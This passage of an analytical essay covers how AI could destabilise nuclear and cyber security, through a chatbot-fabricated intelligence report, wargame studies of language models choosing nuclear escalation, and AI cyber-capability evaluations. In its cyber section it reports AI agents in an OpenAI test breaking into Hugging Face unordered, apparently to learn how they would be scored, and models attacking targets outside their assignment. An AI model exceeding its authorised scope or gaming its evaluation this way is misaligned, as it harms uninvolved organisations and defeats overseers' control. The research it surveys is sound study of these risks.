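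One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Others complained that AI had increased the pressure to produce reports quickly. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of them described younger analysts as more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny.

### How a false warning becomes a provocation

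The officers who received the report in the spring were fighting a war over nuclear weapons, so they had reason to take any hint of nuclear cargo seriously. Like the operators in Schelling's account of warning systems, they may have accepted evidence they would have questioned in calmer times.

Using the chatbot removed some of the usual reasons for doubt. Analysts normally become more confident when two independent sources agree. When a chatbot blends a public record and a secret intercept into one answer, the reader may think that both support it when perhaps neither does. In this case, writing the answer up in the standard format also hid where it had come from. In Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called for analysts to keep checking information against several sources.

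If the Americans had boarded the ship, China could have learned from the shipper what was on board. Its leaders would have known that the accusation was false, but would have had no reason to suspect that a chatbot was behind it. An armed search for cargo that did not exist would have looked to them like a pretext, perhaps for stopping Chinese trade with Iran. An accusation made in honest error can therefore alarm a rival more than a justified one, because the rival knows it did nothing to provoke the accusation.

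If China had then sent warships to escort its merchant vessels, American commanders who still believed the report might have taken the escorts as proof that the cargo was important. Each side would have come to see the other as more hostile because of the other's response to the same error. Schelling's two governments push each other towards attack in the same way.

The incident illustrates only the beginning of the sequence, because events stopped before China had to respond. The report also contained no warning of an attack on the United States. Boarding a cargo ship would not have threatened China's missiles, and Beijing could have responded in many ways short of war. The Maritime Executive expected a significant diplomatic incident, which seems a better guess than the war CNN's source had in mind.

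Chinese commentary after the story appeared was fairly calm. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the two countries should set up safeguards to stop technical failures from turning into security crises. But he spoke months later, when American journalists had already explained the mistake, and nobody had boarded the ship. During a boarding, Chinese officials would have had only the American accusation and their own knowledge that it was wrong.

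Time also helped, because a cargo ship moves slowly enough for someone to reread the manifest. Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to decide that the missiles on his screen were probably not real, though he at least knew that the warning had come from a machine.

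## Simulated crises with AI decision-makers

Nuclear crises are too rare to show how AI would change them, so researchers simulate them. They want to know whether AI systems would act too fast for people to stop them, and whether they would tend to favour striking first. Most of the recent experiments can only address the second question, because they put language models in charge of invented states that take turns, so neither side can act faster than the other.

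### Early experiments

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame of a conventional conflict in which the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. That makes some sense as a threat, because a weapon that fires without waiting for permission is harder to dismiss as a bluff. But it leaves both sides less time to back down, and the researchers expected machines to be worse than people at recognising an attempt to do so.

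One exploratory game shows that machine speed can cause unintended escalation, but it does not show how often this would happen. Because the game simulated a conventional conflict, it also provides little evidence about missiles that have to survive a first strike.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models make decisions for eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. In each game, the same model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack.

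Every model escalated at first, even when the game began at peace, and none later de-escalated by a statistically significant amount. They all kept building up their militaries, although disarming would have increased their influence abroad and stability at home. This looks like the security dilemma, but fear was not the only reason to arm, because some countries had instructions to change the world order and others to preserve it.

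GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the games that began at peace, nuclear attacks made up 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, or about one attack per game, since each game contained hundreds of actions. For the raw version of GPT-4, the figure was 7 per cent. In one game, GPT-3.5 played a country called Red, which launched a full nuclear attack after its rival, Purple, acquired nuclear weapons. Red's aim was to remove the threat and establish its dominance. Rivera and colleagues call this a first-strike tactic. It was closer to a preventive attack than a preemptive one, since Red's stated worry was Purple's new capability.

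The paper presents its simulations as a proof of concept, and the models it tested are now long out of date. Even two models from the same company, OpenAI, differed widely, with GPT-3.5 among the most escalatory and GPT-4 among the least, which is a good reason not to generalise from any one model.

### The King's College London games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reports a more detailed experiment at King's College London with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two opposing states loosely resembled the superpowers around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 and a much larger army.

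In each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The models saw only descriptions of the options, which the game scored on a hidden scale from −95 to 1,000. Whichever side chose the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushed the action up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental.

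Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The 95 per cent figure is probably an upper limit on deliberate use, because it seems to count every action that scored 450 or more, and two of the actions in that range are only threats. Accidents could also have pushed a threat over that threshold.

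All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and an accident turned it into all-out war.

The models mostly discussed tactical nuclear weapons as ways to avoid defeat or prove resolve. Claude argued that backing down would invite challenges from rivals around the world. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Gemini sometimes cultivated a reputation for being unpredictable. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one, although they sometimes reduced the violence. Their threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

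### Deadlines and expected defeat

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory when time ran out won. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves. On the hidden scale for actions, all-out conventional war scored 100 and the first use of a nuclear weapon scored 450.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
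|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour much under deadlines, crossing the nuclear threshold in all eight games with a deadline, compared with one of six without. Claude's record worsened sharply under deadlines even though its choices hardly changed, largely because it lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2.

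GPT-5.2's reasoning suggests that expected defeat mattered at least as much as the deadline. It was behind on the last turn of a contest over minerals and wrote that it would have no later chance to recover. It called nuclear use extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Fearon's declining state is in a similar position when its prospects collapse all at once.

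The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the deadline. Two of the four stories threatened the player's state or government with destruction, which could have made a model more aggressive with or without a deadline. But GPT-5.2 also escalated in the mineral contest, where survival was not at stake. Payne adds that in early rounds without an enforced deadline, the model held back even when told that it had to strike first to survive. The deadline therefore probably had its own effect, though 21 games are too few to measure it well.

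He suspects that OpenAI's safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome it. Outsiders cannot check this because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought GPT-5.2 far more restrained than it was.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models could tell their opponents that an escalation had been unintended, and the instructions prompted them to consider it, but none did. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. China could have made the same mistake if American forces had boarded its ship because of the false report about nuclear cargo.

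### How much the rules decided

Critics of these games object that the scenarios push models towards escalation, and the objection is hard to answer for Payne's first-strike scenario. According to each side's briefing, its opponent might launch within hours, whoever struck first would probably survive, and failing to act meant certain destruction. In terms of Schelling's threshold, this puts the chance of being attacked close to 100 per cent and makes waiting as dangerous as possible, so any player who believed the briefing would attack.

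Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn of one such game, explaining that "the window for preemptive action is closing". The briefing had used almost the same words, so Gemini may have been repeating its instructions more than reasoning its way to a first strike. Claude questioned the same briefing, noting that the available intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was meant to prevent. It began by pulling its forces back and eventually won.

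Payne argues that the models would have behaved alike if the Cold War setting had dictated the results. This is a fair defence of the differences he found between them, but a weaker defence of the overall rate of nuclear use, because a briefing can push every model in the same direction without making them all behave the same way.

The scoring also rewarded escalation directly. The side that escalated further gained territory, so conceding usually meant losing territory. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out attacks on the same turn. If one side launched alone, it could gain enough territory to win before the other had a turn to retaliate.

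In effect, the rules allowed a disarming strike to succeed. The games therefore show how models behave when striking first can win, but not whether forces that were sure to survive a first strike would deter them.

Another objection is that a model suffers no consequences if it loses. Rivera and colleagues cite research on older computer-assisted wargames, which also tended to escalate more than games played by people. One explanation was that the computers did not adequately account for the moral and human consequences of war. Payne likewise suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But people who play wargames do not die if they lose either, and they still tend to be more cautious, so their restraint must come from something they bring to the game.

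### Newer models and human players

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. The researchers were from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. They described a situation and asked the model to recommend one option from a list, with no game, opponent or score. Of their 151 scenarios, 76 concerned escalation. They varied the countries and wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

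Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

Payne's 95 per cent is the share of games with any nuclear use, whereas these figures are shares of individual answers, so the results are closer than they look. His games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include at least one. Reaching 95 per cent would take a rate of about 9 per cent per choice. The gap between 2 and 9 per cent is still large, and newer models cannot fully explain it, because GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. The opponents, deadlines and rewards in Payne's games probably account for much of it.

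Describing the crisis in frightening terms seems to matter less. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some prompts that said the country's survival was at risk and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option. This increased GPT-5.2's nuclear threats and strikes by about four percentage points, and the largest increase for any model was about eight. Five of the eight models showed no significant change.

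The country being advised made a bigger difference. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. In a small sample of answers written for China, a quarter mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer on all five attempts at a question about escalation only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked such a question once could not know that asking again might have produced very different advice.

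Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so none of this shows whether people would have done better. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also made little distinction between different kinds of opponent. The study supports the view that models lean towards escalation, but it tested older models and cannot show how people and models compare when nuclear weapons are available.

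### From models to governments

The most sweeping criticism comes from AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, which argues that no political leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life, or follow its advice against their own judgement. Like Horowitz, it stresses the lack of real training data. It also notes that none of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects was for making nuclear decisions.

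It also says that Payne's models turned to nuclear weapons "95% of the time", which mistakes the share of games for the share of choices. But its main point is convincing, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His games are poor evidence that a machine will start a nuclear war on its own.

A model could still influence the decision by giving advice. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, Chris McGuire says that the president must keep the decision to launch, but that AI has to be used throughout the rest of the nuclear command system. He expects it to help hugely in detecting attacks. In the earlier example with a threshold of 20 per cent, an AI system that raised the government's estimate of the danger from 15 to 25 per cent would lead the government to attack, even though it had not delegated any decision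 to the system.

When a model serves as an adviser, its forecasts matter more than its willingness to launch. In Payne's data, Gemini on average expected its opponents to be more aggressive than they were, while GPT-5.2 expected them to be less so. Claude had almost no overall bias. An adviser like Gemini could frighten a government into attacking, while one like GPT-5.2 could leave it unprepared. Gemini also made the opposite error twice, dismissing GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs shortly before GPT-5.2 launched a major nuclear attack.

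AI Frontiers is probably right that leaders would not blindly follow a model's recommendation to launch. It is less clear that they would notice a biased estimate in an intelligence assessment, particularly with only minutes to read it. Experiments in which models play both sides cannot settle this question, because they leave out the officials who would have to decide whether to believe the advice. They also cannot show whether fear of a rival's AI would make a government more likely to attack, since the models were responding to missiles and armies and had no information about any AI on the other side.

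## Autonomous cyber operations

The models in these games had information about the other side's armies and missiles. A government that fears a cyberattack has much less, because its rival prepares the attack inside the government's own computers and tries to stay hidden. AI has made some of this work faster, and in July 2026 AI agents carried out an intrusion that nobody had ordered.

### Breaking in for safety

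In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan applied the security dilemma to hacking. He argued that two nations that do not want to harm each other, but do not trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

A serious cyberattack takes long preparation inside the target's network. A state can build and test a missile at home and aim it almost anywhere, but code that damages one plant's machines may be useless against another's. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, cite Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iranian centrifuges. Its makers spent months if not years on reconnaissance, and their code would not have worked on North Korean centrifuges. The hackers who cut off power to hundreds of thousands of Ukrainians in 2015 and 2016 also prepared inside the networks they attacked. A review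 of the 2015 attack rated their patient reconnaissance above their tools and expertise. Attacks that need no such access, like the Iranian ones on American banks in 2012, have done little damage. Buchanan and Cunningham think a state that waits for a crisis before breaking in will almost certainly be too late.

The other reason is defensive. A government that cannot keep intruders out can enter the networks they work from and learn what they are planning. The United States did this in the late 1990s, when it hacked into Russian computers after finding Russian intruders in its own unclassified networks.

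A victim that discovers an intruder in its network usually cannot tell whether the aim is espionage or sabotage. Both use the same methods, and an intruder who broke in to read files can later delete them. There is some evidence that the 2015 blackout in Ukraine began as espionage. The intruder cannot offer much reassurance, because it would have to admit which networks it had entered. The victim would also know that the intruder could change its mind, which is a small version of Fearon's commitment problem.

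American officials have misread intrusions before. In 1998, at a tense moment with Iraq, three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor hacked into the US military's logistics and communications networks, and officials feared that Saddam Hussein was preparing a crippling attack.

In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a scholarly discussion of Buchanan's book, Rebecca Slayton objected that states rarely hack just to protect their own computers. The United States and Israel wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, and Chinese industrial spies wanted an economic advantage. She added that military agencies seek funding by claiming that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, and that security companies profit from the same anxiety. Buchanan replied that policymakers' beliefs about the offence-defence balance matter more than the actual balance. His reply addresses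 her doubts about the balance better than her point about motives. If most intrusions are driven by ambition rather than fear, a government that assumes the worst about an intruder will often be right.

### Volt Typhoon

The best-known state example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies say works for China. In February 2024 the agencies confirmed that it had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, according to TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024). A month later CISA (2024), the American cybersecurity agency, published a joint assessment that the group wanted to be in position for disruptive or destructive attacks if a major crisis or war broke out with the United States. The hackers relied on "living off the land", using tools already installed on a system instead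 of their own software, which leaves less for a defender to find.

The length and depth of the access could not have revealed that purpose. In August 2025 CISA and its partners reported that other Chinese hackers, whose activity overlaps with a group known as Salt Typhoon, had also kept long-term access to critical infrastructure, but to feed a worldwide espionage system. The choice of targets probably helped distinguish the two groups, since a water utility has few secrets worth years of effort. Buchanan and Cunningham accept that an intrusion into industrial control systems is more likely to be preparation for an attack. The ambiguity is therefore greatest in a network that both holds secrets and controls weapons.

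Air University's *Operational Preparation of the Homeland* interprets the Chinese campaigns as a way to delay American forces during a crisis by threatening the civilian systems they depend on. A Chinese planner could call this access defensive because it might keep the United States out of a war near China's coast, while an American official would see the same access as preparation to cut off Americans' water and power.

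Volt Typhoon fits only part of Buchanan's argument. It shows a state gaining access long before it would use that access, but no public evidence suggests that the hackers were trying to protect Chinese networks. The account of their purpose is also an intelligence judgement by China's main rival, which outsiders cannot fully verify.

### An advantage that expires

A hacker's access to a system is probably less durable than a missile in a silo, because the next software update might end it. Many of the most valuable intrusions rely on a zero day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers and users. Once they find and repair it, the attacker loses its way in. Slayton notes that the target can also cut off access by accident when it changes its systems, and that an intruder is more likely to be discovered the longer it waits.

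Suppose a state has hidden access to 100 enemy networks, and the enemy finds and closes 5 per cent of what remains each month. After a year the state still has access to 54. If a crisis then begins and the enemy searches harder, closing 10 per cent of what remains each day, waiting a week would leave the state with about 26. It would be in the position of Powell's temporarily strong state, with a lead that shrinks in days. A government that would otherwise allow another week of talks would have a reason to attack before its access disappears.

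In the same roundtable, however, Jon Lindsay points out that a failed attack exposes the attacker's methods and ends any spying that depended on them. Intelligence about the enemy is most valuable in a crisis, so a government may prefer to keep listening rather than attack. Some flaws also last longer than the example assumes. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) cite research suggesting that defenders seldom find the same flaws as attackers, though they say the question is not settled.

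A state cannot easily deter a rival with a secret flaw it has found in the rival's systems. If it names the flaw, the rival patches it, and if it gives no details, the rival may not believe the threat. Japan had the same problem with its war plans in 1904. A state could give up one flaw to prove that it can find them, but the rival would still have to guess how many others it had. American agencies partly demonstrated China's capability for it when they publicised Volt Typhoon. But CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* also told network owners how to respond, beginning with patching internet-facing systems.

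If one country's AI is better at finding security flaws, a rival can undo that advantage by building or copying a similar AI, or by repairing the flaws in any way it can.

### What AI had changed by autumn 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI said the best models two years earlier could barely manage beginner-level tasks.

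AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version was also the first model to solve a second simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

These networks were small and undefended, and the testers gave the models initial access. The models did not have to break in or stay hidden for months, the stages that slow the kind of operation Buchanan describes.

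AISI also estimates how long a task a model can complete on its own. It works out how long a human expert would need for various tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

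Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, but AISI cannot tell whether they mark a new, faster trend. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks can no longer measure that model's limit. AISI also restricts how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the newest models can do.

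OpenAI's ratings of its own models' cyber risk also rose quickly. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a "High" cybersecurity risk, as a precaution. On 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach "Critical", the top level in its rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. OpenAI was judging its own product, and it had a commercial reason to make Astra sound powerful but also a reason to avoid a label that restricted what it could sell.

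If AI could reduce the preparation for an attack from months to days, states would have less need to hide in each other's networks in peacetime. They could wait and break in during a crisis, when the victim would find an intrusion most frightening. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can shorten preparation this much. AISI says its results do not show how well these abilities would work against defended real-world systems.

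### An intrusion nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told them to. METR, a research non-profit, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test would score them.

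The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials would have spent that week denying any involvement, in good faith but wrongly. If they had then admitted that American software had acted without orders, Beijing would have had little reason to believe them. Similarly, the models in Payne's games treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate.

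The incident happened during a company's test of cyber skills, so it is weak evidence of how often military systems would act in unintended ways. But Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September The Next Web reported a simulation in which AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards on an early version of Astra. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A military that wanted to use the model for attacks would probably have those safeguards off, although ordinary users would not.

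Nina Kollars, another reviewer in the roundtable, suggests that doubt about whether a government was behind an attack may also lead states not to retaliate. Restraint would be hardest if the intruder had reached a network that controls nuclear weapons.

### From a shared network to a nuclear crisis

Armed forces often use the same satellites, radars and communication links for conventional and nuclear weapons. China's Rocket Force operates both kinds of missile. American planners preparing for a conventional war over Taiwan would want access to the networks that direct China's conventional missiles. If one of those networks also carried orders to nuclear units, American hackers could penetrate China's nuclear command and control without intending to threaten it.

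If Chinese leaders found intruders in their network, they would not know whether an order to retaliate would get through until the intruders were removed and the network was cleaned. That takes time they may not have. Buchanan and Cunningham expect defenders to find more intruders in a crisis because they look harder.

The discovery should alarm them less if they think spying is common. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of an imminent American attack at 10 per cent, and believe that if an attack were coming, there would be a 90 per cent chance of finding American hackers in the network. A specialist who knows that both countries spy constantly might expect to find them there 60 per cent of the time even if no attack were coming. The discovery should raise the specialist's estimate of the danger only to about 14 per cent. A minister who thinks hackers would be there only 10 per cent of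 the time if no attack were coming should raise the estimate to 50 per cent. Only the minister's estimate exceeds the 20 per cent threshold for striking first in the earlier example. Buchanan and Cunningham worry that the people who understand routine hacking may not be present when leaders decide.

Leaders who are frightened but unwilling to attack could scatter their mobile missiles or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the leadership. American officers who didn't know about the hack might interpret the missile movements as preparation for an attack.

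Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that an undiscovered intrusion is also dangerous, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win. Russia similarly misjudged Japan in 1904.

No crisis has tested whether a state would escalate after mistaking cyber espionage for preparation to attack. Buchanan and Cunningham had to rely on official documents, leaders' statements and Chinese military writing, and they call their findings tentative. Official American policy recognised in 2020 that a victim might make this mistake, although the United States had recently loosened its controls on cyber operations. Chinese authors knew that it was hard to distinguish an attack from preparation for one, but did not discuss how this could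 lead to escalation. The two countries had no crisis hotline for cyber incidents, though later talks considered limits on cyberattacks.

Fearon's advice to disconnect nuclear systems and put codes on paper would help. But a government that runs its nuclear and conventional forces through shared equipment would have to buy much of that equipment twice, and it could never be certain that it had found every connection.

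### When both sides find more flaws

AI helps both attackers and defenders look for software flaws, so it is not obvious which side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the offence-defence balance changes when both sides put in more effort. They compare defending software to defending a border. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate its forces and break through a gap, but when both are large enough, the defender can cover the whole border.

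In their model, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, independently of each other. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so for *A* and *D* up to *N* it can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If the attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker can use about nine. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25. If each finds 90, that number falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. As both sides search harder, the attacker therefore benefits at first and the defender later.

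In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, but in practice someone still has to repair it. The next table extends the model to cases where the defender repairs only some of the flaws it finds before the attacker uses them.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | If it repairs 80% | If it repairs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
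| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If the defender repairs 80 per cent of the flaws it finds, the attacker's gains still peak and then fall as tools for finding flaws improve, but they never reach zero. At 50 per cent, the gains keep rising as the tools improve. The defender has to repair more than half of the flaws it finds to reach the later, safer phase, in which the attacker's gains fall.

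Automated repair could make a large difference. If AI can write, test and install a fix within hours of finding a flaw, the defender moves towards the left-hand results. AISI says that cyber defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, which is good evidence about discovery but much weaker evidence about repair. Makers no longer support some older systems, and Slayton notes that industrial control systems are hard to repair. An operator may also refuse to let software change a power station's controls without weeks of testing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the defender's eventual advantage depends on companies paying for defence.

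Relaxing two of the model's other assumptions would shift the advantage in opposite directions. The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, but if both use similar AI tools they may find the same ones, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would favour the defender. It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If the defender's programmers keep adding them, the defender has to find and repair flaws faster than they appear.

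Defenders do better if they get the tools first. If they can find 90 of 100 flaws while attackers can find only 50, attackers are left with just five they can use, compared with 25 when both sides find 50. This is the best argument for restricting access to a model like Astra at first, but the benefit lasts only until attackers get something similar, perhaps from an open-weight model. But Beijing has no reason to assume that Americans with early access to the best flaw-finding AI will use it only for repairs, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for detecting flaws can also help attackers exploit them.

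Slayton thinks the balance between offense and defense in cyberspace depends on the two opponents and how well each manages its systems. As AI improves, a nuclear command network with a large budget and few outside connections could become safer, while a small water utility becomes easier to attack. In that case, AI would increase the threat from groups like Volt Typhoon much more than the threat to a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

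### Why cyberattacks rarely disarm anyone

States have seldom got the decisive results from cyber weapons that theory predicts, according to Defense Priorities, an American think tank. It cites work by Lennart Maschmeyer to argue that physical weapons offer more speed, control and intensity. The cyberattacks that caused blackouts in Ukraine were impressive, but the power came back within hours. Even Stuxnet is a doubtful success. Slayton (2017) weighed Stuxnet's costs and benefits in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* and found that it probably favoured the defence.

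A cyberattack meant to disarm a nuclear state would be harder still. If the state's leaders could send a launch order by five independent routes, and the attacker had an 80 per cent chance of blocking each one, it would block all five only about a third of the time. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, or be sure that its access still worked until it tried.

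The attacker also has more to lose from cyberattacks if it depends on its networks more than the defender does. Erik Gartzke, whom Slayton cites, argues that if an attacking army needs more coordination than a defending one, cyber weapons help the defender. By that reasoning, a nuclear first strike should be especially easy to disrupt, because thousands of steps have to go right at nearly the same moment.

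Cyberattacks have also caused less escalation than the theory would suggest. Jacquelyn Schneider studied wargames with American officials and military personnel, and found that players avoided cyberattacks early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because ordinary weapons seemed more effective. In surveys, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Lindsay thinks hacking may even give rivals a way to compete without fighting. Buchanan accepted in 2018 that no state had yet answered a cyberattack with a physical strike, but he did not find this very reassuring. In 2020, he and Cunningham noted that the great powers had not faced a military crisis with one another since acquiring cyber weapons.

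A cyberattack is least likely to disarm a country whose forces can wait to fire. A submarine that misses an order in the morning can receive it at night, so the attacker would have to block its communications for as long as it stayed at sea. A country that relies on launch on warning has much less time. If it has to fire its silo missiles within half an hour, it could lose most of them to a cyberattack that delays the warning or the order by 20 minutes, even if engineers repaired the affected systems that afternoon. China appears to be moving towards launch on warning, so it has more reason than before to fear a brief failure and to treat an intrusion into its warning system as the start of an attack.

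## The proposal to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

Data centres are much easier to disable than a nuclear arsenal because they are in known places, need enormous amounts of electricity and cannot be moved quickly. A state that could not disarm the United States might still be able to stop an American company from finishing a particular AI system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on that possibility.

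Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of Scale AI) define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". They predict that if one state tries to build it first and dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the project, and they think this prospect should discourage states from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

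### From spying to strikes

If only one state had superintelligence, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it might even overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, though that would be extremely hard. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. Other governments might therefore want to stop the project even if they trusted the people running it.

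Both fears depend on how fast AI advances. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs a better one. A lead of a few months might then become enormous before rivals could catch up.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, questioned whether one state could get so far ahead. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to them and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers. They argued that recursion is the most plausible path to dominance, and that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. The rising state in Fearon's account has the same difficulty making its promises credible.

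The sabotage would start with espionage to find out what the rival was building and where. Next, an insider might covertly tamper with the training data, or hackers might quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling systems or power supply. The next step would be missile strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary.

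*Superintelligence Strategy* denies that it advocates attacks. It argues that AI powers already face the threat of sabotage because sabotage is fairly easy, but it also seeks to make the situation more stable. Delaney's (2025) review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction that states will sabotage rivals' projects from the recommendation that they should, and notes that the original paper defended both. A reader can accept the prediction and still think the situation it describes is a disaster.

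### Preventive attack under the name of deterrence

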